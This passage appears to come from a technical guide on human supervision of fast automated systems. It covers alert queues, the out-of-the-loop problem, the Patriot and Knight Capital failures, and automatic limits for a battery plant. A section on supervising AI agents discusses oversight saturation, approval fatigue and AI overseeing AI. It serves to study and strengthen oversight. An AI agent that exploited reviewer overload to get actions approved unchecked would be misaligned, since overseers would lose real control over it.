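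Later models therefore add other influences to bandwidth. The SEEV model predicts where people look from salience (how much something stands out), effort (how far the eyes have to move), expectancy (how often it is likely to change) and value (how much it matters). Senders's bandwidth corresponds to expectancy. For the battery plant, this suggests placing the power reading near the middle of the supervisor's view and making a large gap from the target visible from the corner of the eye, for instance by changing the colour of the whole panel.

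### The battery supervisor's chances

The battery supervisor has 8 seconds and needs 5 of them after a look, so the look has to come within 3 seconds of the start of the fault. With one look every 20 seconds, and a fault that is equally likely to start at any moment between looks, the chance of this is

(8 − 5)/20 = 3/20 = 15%

Allowing for the average display delay of 1 second gives 2/20, the one-in-ten chance mentioned earlier.

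To be certain of acting in time, even with no display delay, the supervisor would have to look every 3 seconds. At 0.4 seconds a look, this would take 13% of the supervisor's time. But people don't look at regular intervals. If the looks come at random, an average of T seconds apart, the chance of looking in time is 1 − e^(−3/T). With an average of 3 seconds, the supervisor would be in time for only 63% of faults. A 99% chance would require a look every 0.65 seconds on average, which would take about 60% of the supervisor's time.

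### Why queues grow

While the supervisor looks at one panel, the others have to wait. Senders and colleagues suggested analysing attention as a queue, and the same mathematics applies to alarms and to decisions that need a person's approval.

Let λ be the number of items that arrive per hour and μ the number a person can deal with per hour. The load is ρ = λ/μ. (Here ρ no longer means a correlation.) For items that arrive independently at random, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give the average wait before the person starts on an item as

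wait = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²)/2] × s

where s is the average time spent on an item and c² measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). The formula requires ρ to be below 1. If each alert takes a minute on average and c² is 1, the waits are:

| Alerts per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
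| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 59 minutes |

Going from 57 to 59 alerts an hour triples the wait, because the supervisor can clear a backlog only in spare time. Suppose a phone call takes the supervisor away for 10 minutes. At 50% load, 5 minutes of work piles up, and the supervisor catches up in 10 minutes. At 95% load, 9.5 minutes of work piles up, but the supervisor has only 3 free minutes an hour to clear it, so catching up takes more than three hours.

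When the load is above 100%, the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting how much AI output institutions have to review, describes the backlog from one period to the next as

Qₜ₊₁ = max(0, Qₜ + Aₜ − K)

where Q is the review time the backlog needs, A is the review time that new items need, and K is a cap on the time reviewers spend. The cap protects reviewers from overload, so they can keep checking properly, but it doesn't limit the wait. If an office can review for 100 hours a week and receives 110 hours of work, a new item will wait a full week after ten weeks. That may be acceptable for a document but not for an alarm.

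### Alarm floods

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than people can deal with them. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures from the security company Vectra AI on teams that protect computer networks. The average team received 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds, and could not deal with 67% of them.

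The team therefore dealt with about 1,480 alerts a day, or one a minute. If that was the most it could handle, its load was about 300% of capacity. A team that worked through every alert in order would be 3,000 alerts, or two days' work, behind after one day and two weeks behind after a week.

The teams also said that 83% of the alerts were false. Without those, about 760 a day would remain and the load would be a comfortable 51%. But nobody knows in advance which alerts are false. Conklin and colleagues report that analysts learn to ignore whole types of alert that usually turn out to be harmless. This keeps the queue short, but they will also miss a real attack that triggers an alert of that type. Hospitals have a similar problem. Conklin and colleagues also cite up to 350 alarms per intensive care bed per day, and studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid. A nurse with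 two beds at that rate would hear an alarm about every two minutes.

These averages understate the problem in a plant, where a single fault can set off many alarms at once. Suppose the battery fault immediately triggers forty alarms and the supervisor needs 5 seconds for each. The supervisor finishes the first alarm after 5 seconds and the second after 10, by which time the plant is damaged. If the alarms appear in random order, the important one has a 1 in 40 chance of coming first. A control room with six alarms on a normal day can still fail this way.

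More staff would help little, because the flood of alarms is over in seconds. The owner should group alarms that have a common cause and put the one with the least time left to respond at the top of the list. Ordering the list this way is another use for a separate time budget for each harm.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents can produce actions faster than people can review them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist for some time before anything visibly fails.

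AI can lengthen a queue even when it saves time on the average task. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a team that does each task by hand in about an hour with one that reviews AI drafts in half an hour. In their example, the reviewer misses an error in 15% of the AI tasks, and each of those tasks takes more than two hours to fix later. The AI tasks still take less time on average, 51 minutes, but their times vary much more. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the AI team. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the manual team is then close to its limit.

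Their model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. A reviewer who weighs the cost of delay against the cost of missed errors should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

π* = θ/(κK)

where θ is the cost of using an hour of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is now the loss from a missed error. A longer queue raises θ, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, which raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of error then goes through unchecked, although the reviewer would have examined it on a quieter day. This is a calculation about an ideal reviewer, not an observation of real ones. But it suggests that telling reviewers to be more careful won't solve the problem if the queue stays the same.

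An owner can instead calculate how many actions people have time to review. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions an hour, and two reviewers can each check one a minute. To keep the reviewers' load at 80%, the system can send them 96 actions an hour, or just under 10%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a classifier that works within such a limit. It passes uncertain cases to people, and when they have too little time, it allows a higher error rate so that it can pass on fewer. The number of reviewers therefore affects how many mistakes the system makes, and the owner should choose the error rate openly when deciding on staffing.

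The budget should also allow for changes in how much a reviewer can handle. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating a submarine operator's workload from the vessel's depth, manoeuvres and nearby traffic, and holding back low-value alerts when the operator is busy. They have not yet tested whether these measurements predict how well people review.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long items wait. If the load goes above that maximum, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. The waiting time should be compared with the time budget for the harm an action could do. If an agent's payment becomes irreversible after an hour and the oldest request has been waiting for two hours, the agent must hold the payment until someone approves it, because a reviewer who sees it too late to reverse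 it can only find out what went wrong.

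## Keep the supervisor's understanding current

A supervisor with enough time and an accurate display may still not understand what it shows. One reason is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only watch automation lose awareness and skill. The loss stays hidden until they have to take over.

### Why people lose track

Supervisors lose track partly because watching a process takes less thought than running it. Someone who runs a process by hand has to predict what each action will do, and soon finds out whether the prediction was right. Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that a supervisor only has to agree or disagree with what a computer does. A person can do that without predicting what will happen next.

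Vigilance also fades during long, monotonous tasks. A supervisor who checks the battery panel every 20 seconds does so 1,440 times in an eight-hour shift. If the plant has one serious fault in two years, supervisors across all shifts will check the panel more than three million times and almost always find nothing wrong. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which people's minds wandered between 24% and 60% of the time. In one simulator study, pilots were more likely to think about unrelated matters when the automation was flying and they had nothing to do, although they could have used the time to plan ahead.

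Supervisors who are wide awake can still be complacent, trusting the machine too much to check it properly. Gouraud and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which volunteers worked on a flight simulation while automation monitored for faults and sometimes missed them. The volunteers found over 70% of faults when they did the monitoring themselves, but far fewer when the automation did it and they had two other tasks. The decline disappeared when they had no other tasks, which suggests that they had moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it. Shorter shifts may help a bored supervisor, but they won't stop a busy one from neglecting a panel that is nearly always right.

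Automation can also hide trouble by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot masked the effects of a failing engine until it could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet. The same thing could happen in the battery plant. Suppose ten battery modules supply 4 MW each and can each supply up to 5 MW. If two modules fail, the controller raises the other eight to 5 MW and the screen still shows 40 MW. When a third fails, the power drops to 35 MW, and the supervisor sees one sudden fault even though two modules had already failed.

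The last cause is lost skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including situations nobody foresaw. Operators then face the hardest cases after months without practice. Bainbridge added that the problem could go unnoticed in the first automated plants because their operators had learned the process by running it manually, which their successors would not have done.

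### Experiments on taking over

An experiment that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995 suggests that passive watching can itself make supervisors lose track. People made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. The five levels of control ranged from fully manual to fully automated. When the program failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to reach their own decisions. They knew the basic facts (perception, in Endsley's three levels) about as well as people who had worked by hand, but had a weaker grasp of what the facts meant for the journey (understanding). Showing them more readings might therefore not have helped.

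Endsley and Kaber then tried to find out which parts of a task people should keep. Their experiment appears in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and the earlier paper by Kaber and Endsley describes what seems to be the same one. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes that moved toward the centre of a screen. There were more boxes than anyone could clear, so the students had to plan. The researchers compared ten ways of dividing the work between person and computer, four of which are shown here:

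| Level of automation | Who works out the options | Who chooses | Who carries out the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In some ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. In others, the researchers froze the screen and asked the student what was happening.

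Students cleared the most boxes with action support and batch processing. They recovered worst from failures under batch processing and automated decision making, where they lined up boxes in advance for the computer. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and ignoring the present. Yet automated decision making was one of the levels of automation at which students best understood the state of the task. A supervisor can therefore know the plan well and still be slow to respond when the machine stops carrying it out.

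The students had no other duties, and failures came every few minutes. A control room supervisor who watches ten panels and sees one failure in two years has more reasons to neglect the automation and less practice at recovering when it fails.

### What 18 experiments found together

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. To describe whether results improved or worsened as the automation did more, they used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

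τ = (C − D)/√(n₁n₂)

The calculation of τ uses every pair of conditions in an experiment. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the higher score, and D is the number in which it had the lower score. n₁ is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and n₂ is the number that differ in score. The researchers counted scores as different only if the difference was statistically significant. If an experiment compares three degrees of automation and only the highest degree gives a higher score, τ is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

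| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

More automation generally improved routine work and made failures harder to handle. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

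These averages show the direction of the effects better than their size. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference gives a τ of +1 or −1, whether people lost half a second or a minute. The evidence for losses in manual performance and awareness is also weaker than the evidence for the benefits. The researchers used one-sided tests, meaning they tested for effects only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 for manual performance and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

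The trade-off seemed strongest when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance. For manual performance after a failure it was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured this, so the figure is a weak basis for a design rule.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) asked 204 students to keep aircraft apart in an air traffic simulation. The automation resolved conflicts by itself for half of the students, while for the rest it highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left the decision to them. Both systems missed six of 30 conflicts. The two groups caught a similar share of these, but students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer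 to do so. A controller with several minutes to separate two aircraft could tolerate that delay, but it is longer than the total time available at the battery plant.

People can fail to check a machine's advice even when they are the ones who act on it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students manage faults in a simulated life-support system. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student agreed. Only students with the third aid had trouble returning to manual work, but complacency appeared with all three. In two earlier studies with the same kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it properly. A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that some people look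 at a reading that contradicts the diagnosis but don't take it in.

### The dispute over realistic simulators

Most participants in these experiments were students learning an unfamiliar task. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the same trade-off among professionals. Licensed nuclear operating crews carried out procedures with different degrees of computer assistance in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Their measured situation awareness rose as the computer did more. The researchers found no loss of performance when something failed and no change in workload.

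The two had doubted the theory for some time. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question whether the existing data can guide design in complex workplaces at all. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), list simulator studies going back to 1997 from the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme based in Norway.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues defended the trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They mainly object that the automation in the nuclear study never failed. A valve stuck open, but the computerised procedures kept working. A crew might well handle a stuck valve better with more help from a working computer.

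Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. In their own ratings, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

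The objection about the valve has limits, because supervisors have to deal with faults in the plant as well as in the controller, and the nuclear study is relevant to plant faults. A more serious weakness is that the study had only eight crews. Suppose more automation harmed their performance as much, relative to the normal variation, as it slowed the students tested by Griffiths and colleagues. By a rough calculation, an experiment with eight crews would detect that harm only about one time in five. The crews also faced a stuck-open valve in every scenario, so they may have expected it after the first.

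Experts may therefore still be susceptible to the out-of-the-loop problem despite the nuclear study's results, but the student experiments don't measure how badly it affects them. Before owners can estimate the size of the effect in their own control rooms, someone needs to test more crews with automation that itself fails.

### What speed adds

All these experiments used tasks that unfold over seconds or minutes, such as a 60-second repair in the life-support simulation. No participant supervised a loop that acts every few milliseconds, so applying the results to the battery plant is an inference. That inference is reasonable for vigilance, complacency and lost skill, which depend mainly on how long people watch, how rarely the machine fails and what else they have to do.

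Supervisors of a fast loop also can't learn what a single action causes by watching it. In the air traffic simulation, a student could see the automation send one aircraft to a new altitude and then see the conflict disappear. But the battery controller issues 200 commands between two readings on the supervisor's screen. If the power has risen by 3 MW, the supervisor can't tell which commands raised it or whether some of them lowered it.

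The supervisor can learn from experience how the plant's power follows its target from minute to minute. That knowledge may be accurate for years and can make the supervisor confident, but it doesn't help them predict the controller's fast behaviour, such as how it will respond if its measurements arrive an eighth of a second late.

Automation may weaken people's feeling of control even when they can see each action. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), participants steered a simulated aircraft around obstacles. They pressed a button to carry out a course change, saw after a short delay whether it had worked, and estimated the delay. People tend to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time when they feel that they caused the result. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, the estimates grew longer as more of the procedure was automated,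 which suggests a weaker feeling of control. But these estimates measure that feeling only indirectly, and the experiment did not test whether automation made participants worse at noticing faults.

Bainbridge had already noted that when a computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account, the person can check its decisions only by judging whether the results look acceptable.

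### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The official findings on the Tornado show how a supervising crew can have time to act and still make the wrong decision.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, as the aircraft descended toward its base in Kuwait. The battery sent an electronic signal to identify the aircraft but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

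A minute is 12 times as long as the battery supervisor needs to understand a reading and press a button, but the Patriot crew had no independent information for checking the classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they did not have the full picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats more than false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

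In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the operating procedure as largely automatic and attributed this to a design meant for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, so even a low rate of misclassification was dangerous. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

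Complacency was only one cause of the shootdown. The inquiry also criticised the criteria for classifying missiles, the identification equipment and the rules for firing. A more sceptical crew would still have had little evidence with which to challenge the computer's classification, and would have felt that every second spent looking for more risked their own lives.

### People who supervise AI agents

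AI agents put many more people in a supervisor's position. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. Users who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

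They wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Agents are also too new for anyone to have studied their supervisors over ten years. But a programmer who stops writing code loses practice for the same reason Bainbridge's plant operators did.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from the AI company Anthropic to examine how people's supervision of its programming agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

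These users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is the change from "in the loop" to "on the loop". If they were simply becoming complacent, we would expect them to interrupt less. The change may be a sensible use of attention, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions went unnoticed. People who use an agent hundreds of times also probably differ from those who give up early, and they may give it longer and harder tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt.

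Programmers can read an agent's log afterwards and trace an error to a single step, which the battery supervisor can't do by watching the screen. They lose some of this advantage when many agents work at once or when other AI systems check the agents' work. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system.

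### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Use with a 10 ms loop |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate automation | Helps after failures in some student experiments | Only for slower decisions, such as the hourly target |
| Regular manual control | A strong argument but little direct testing | Only for tasks at human speed |
| Failures during training | People check more after seeing an aid fail | Yes, with a simulator or recorded faults |
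| Displays of intent and prediction | Promising but not consistent | Yes, if the forecast leaves enough time to respond |

Intermediate automation gives the person a real part of the task. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory compared it with three alternatives in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015). Participants ran a simulated chemical plant manually, with full automation, with intermediate automation that proposed actions for them to choose from, or with a system that let them decide which of four tasks to automate. More automation improved normal operation but worsened awareness and the response to faults. Letting people decide what to automate gave better normal performance than intermediate automation, but no better awareness or fault handling.

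In the battery plant, the controller could offer the supervisor three power schedules for the next hour to choose from. To choose well, the supervisor would have to think about the battery's charge, its temperature and the expected demand. That would keep their understanding of the slow process current, but it wouldn't help them understand a 4.1 Hz swing.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator where that isn't possible. Nobody can practise sending a hundred commands a second, but the battery supervisor can practise changing the target, narrowing the controller's operating range, disconnecting the plant and restarting it. Restarting deserves particular attention because the supervisor has to do it after every emergency stop and hardly ever does it otherwise.

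A simulator can also replay a fault slowly enough for supervisors to see some of the cause and effect that speed hides. At one-twentieth of normal speed, the 8-second fault takes 2 minutes 40 seconds and each swing takes about 5 seconds, so a person can watch each correction arrive late and make the next swing larger. Showing every command for a full second would take over 13 minutes. Slow motion could give supervisors a false idea of how long they have to act, so each exercise should finish at full speed.

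Training should include faults in the automation as well as in the plant. In the earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues describe, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnosis without checking it. In their own second experiment, failures affected people's reliance on the aid more than good performance did. A crew that has practised only with accurate instruments has no reason to look at an independent meter, so an instructor could have the simulated controller report normal operation while the meter shows a growing swing.

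Some researchers want systems to adjust automatically to the supervisor's state, for example by taking over more work when the person is tired, but the evidence isn't yet good enough to rely on. Griffiths and colleagues found that people caught fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when their workload or fatigue rose above their own average, and more when their trust in the automation rose. An earlier study by the same group had linked higher trust to slower responses.

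A display of intent shows the controller's goal and the effort needed to meet it. For the battery modules, the useful number is the remaining reserve, which falls from 10 MW to 5 MW and then to zero as two modules fail, while the total power stays at 40 MW. This gives the supervisor two warnings before the third failure. A NASA presentation lists this kind of transparency as a way to reduce the problems of high automation. The 2014 analysis of 18 experiments found no benefit from clearer displays, but it had too few experiments to rule one out.

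Supervisors also need help catching up after an interruption. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a short replay of recent events and a timeline with bookmarks, two aids that researchers have tested with operators of several drones. In the battery plant, a timeline could mark each change of target, each module failure and the largest swing since the supervisor last looked.

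Prediction helps most with slow harm. If a faulty controller is emptying the battery, a display that reads "empty in 95 minutes" gives the supervisor plenty of time to find out why. For the swing that grows from 0.1 MW to 10 MW in 8 seconds, a program could estimate the rate of growth and forecast the damage. Suppose it can distinguish the swing from noise once it reaches 0.3 MW, after 1.9 seconds. The supervisor then needs 6 of the remaining 6.1 seconds, 1 to notice the alarm and 5 to respond, so a slightly slower response would be too late. A program that can make the forecast could disconnect the plant without waiting for the supervisor.

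## Decide what the machine must stop by itself

An automatic limit is a rule that a machine enforces by blocking, pausing or stopping a loop. One example is a program that disconnects the battery plant without waiting for the supervisor. Owners have other remedies when people are too slow, and some are simpler.

For each harm, compare the time budget with the supervisor's slow-case response time. If the budget is comfortably longer, a person can deal with that harm. Otherwise, consider these options:

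1. Slow the loop. Gentler corrections or lower power may stretch the time budget until it exceeds the response time.
2. Make each action smaller or reversible. If someone can undo an action, the budget runs until the harm becomes permanent, which may be hours later.
3. Add an automatic limit, provided that an instrument can recognise the danger early enough and the process has a safe state to go to.
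4. If none of these works, don't automate the task.

An owner can combine the first three. In every case people should keep the decisions about goals, limits and restarting, because they can make those at their own speed.

The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, applies a similar rule. Its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), says safety systems should start automatically when a fault needs a fast response, typically in under 30 minutes. Engineers model the fault to find how much time is available, then use task analysis, simulation or observation to find how much time operators need. Operators may start a safety action themselves, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct one.

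Thirty minutes is about 67 times the battery supervisor's slow response of 27 seconds. The figure is long because reactors can fail in many ways that are hard to diagnose, and ONR lets simpler facilities argue for a different one. The Western European regulators' association counts the time from the event that starts the fault, while the UK principles count from when the operator learns of it. An owner who counts from the alarm has to subtract the time before the alarm from the budget.

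### Kinds of limit

| Mechanism | What it measures | How fast it acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bound on output | Each command, before the equipment obeys it | Within one control period | Harmful patterns can fit inside the bound |
| Rate limit | The change since the last command | Within one control period | It adds lag, which can cause oscillation |
| Exposure limit | A running total, such as money at risk or number of actions | As soon as the total reaches the limit | The total is late, incomplete or lets opposite amounts cancel |
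| Trip | A sign of danger over a short window | The length of the window plus the switching time | It misses faults or stops a healthy process |
| Timed pause | An extreme change, actual or imminent | Almost immediately | The cause is still there when the pause ends |
| Fallback to a simpler controller | Whether the main controller is behaving normally | Within a few control periods | The simpler controller can't handle the situation it inherits |

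A rate limit works better against the battery fault than a hard bound of 0 to 60 MW, which would do nothing because the whole swing fits between 30 and 50 MW. At 4.1 Hz the power rises for only about 0.12 seconds before it falls again, so a limit of 20 MW per second keeps each rise to at most 2.4 MW. That holds the swing to 1.2 MW either side of the target, while the plant can still go from 30 to 50 MW in one second.

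The rate limit is a drawback if the grid sometimes needs a faster response than it allows. It also works only on commands that pass through it, so if the swing starts in the power electronics downstream of it, the plant still needs a trip that measures the power itself.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) combines the findings of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and share trading.

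A large investor was selling 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts that follow an index of 500 large US companies, worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on how far it could push the price. When fast traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. They do this when pending stop orders, which become active once the price reaches a set level, would push the price outside a permitted range. The pause begins before those trades happen. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

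CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, attributes the recovery to the pause, saying it let traders enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in that conclusion, and the order of events alone can't prove it, but the pause could plausibly have helped. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on research using the exchange's detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. It describes a large but brief imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers, which other traders absorbed only at a much lower price. If the market lacked buyers only briefly, a pause of a few seconds could give more of them time to arrive.

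In five seconds, a program with a 10 ms control period can recalculate 500 times. A person already watching might place or cancel an order in that time, but could hardly work out why prices were falling. The main advantage of the pause over a human stop is that it didn't require anyone to work that out.

According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, when traders need time to judge what has changed. The pause covered only the futures. In the share market, some orders could still execute at a penny against "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expected to use, and CME Group called for these to be abolished.

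### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in an automatic order router called SMARS. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how orders normally passed through it:

1. SMARS received a "parent" order from another part of Knight's system, for example to buy 1,000 shares.
2. It sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues.
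3. As the venues reported trades, a counter added up the shares.
4. When the total reached the size of the parent order, SMARS stopped sending child orders.

The counter was an exposure limit, and Knight had accidentally disabled it for one old function, Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

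When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and short positions (sales of shares it did not own) worth about $3.15 billion.

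From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the large positions came from.

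They then looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The old Power Peg code on those servers then responded to the flag, and the servers began to fail as the eighth had. The guess was reasonable because they knew the trouble had started with new software, but it made stopping the losses depend on a correct diagnosis. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

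The troubled account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, counting purchases and short positions together, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, enforcing the limit could have stopped the orders within about a second. A limit on purchases minus short positions would have been much weaker, because the difference was only $350 million at the end. The SEC also says Knight lacked a simpler check, which would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

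### Rules on pre-trade limits

A US federal rule requiring such limits, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), was already in force. It requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, that look like duplicates, or that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period. The broker must control these financial limits directly, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

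Knight had reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing the ones it had and confirming that they worked. In the review, it did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

European rules are more specific about stopping and restarting. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must also set a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When it reaches that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Firms also need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders.

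The same regulation requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's average rate, a faulty system would make about 7,400 trades in that time, so a firm also needs limits that block an order before it leaves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to have arrangements for managing volatility, as well as rules about their members' kill functions.

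Limits can become less effective after someone installs them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings by the US brokers' self-regulator, describes thresholds set too high for the firm's business and controls that leave out certain types of order. Some firms raise a limit for the day without making sure it returns to its old value. Others run several controls without adding up a customer's total across them, so the customer can stay under each limit and still trade too much overall.

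FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which reject an order, from soft blocks, which hold it until someone reviews it. A soft block can give a person real influence over a fast system because the order has no effect while it is held. The battery plant's owner could apply one to an unusual change in the hourly power target.

### A trip for the battery plant

The battery plant's trip has to detect a swing near 4 Hz before the swing does damage. Suppose a separate meter measures the power 100 times a second. The trip divides the readings into windows, finds the size of the 4.1 Hz swing that best fits each window, and disconnects the plant if that size exceeds a threshold. A swing's energy is proportional to the square of its size, so a threshold on size is also a threshold on energy.

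Ordinary variation can look like a swing by chance. If it is random from one reading to the next, with standard deviation σ, the chance that a window of N readings shows a false swing larger than a threshold a is about

p = e^(−Na²/4σ²)

A longer window averages out more of the randomness, so it causes fewer false trips. But the trip then happens later because the window takes longer to end, and the average includes more readings from when the swing was small.

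The table uses the fault described earlier, a swing that grows steadily from 0.1 MW to 10 MW in 8 seconds. It assumes a threshold of 1 MW, a standard deviation of 2 MW and a switch that takes 0.1 seconds. Each window starts when the last one ends. A false trip costs $20,000 in lost income and inspection, damage costs $5 million, and the fault occurs once every two years. The expected yearly cost is therefore

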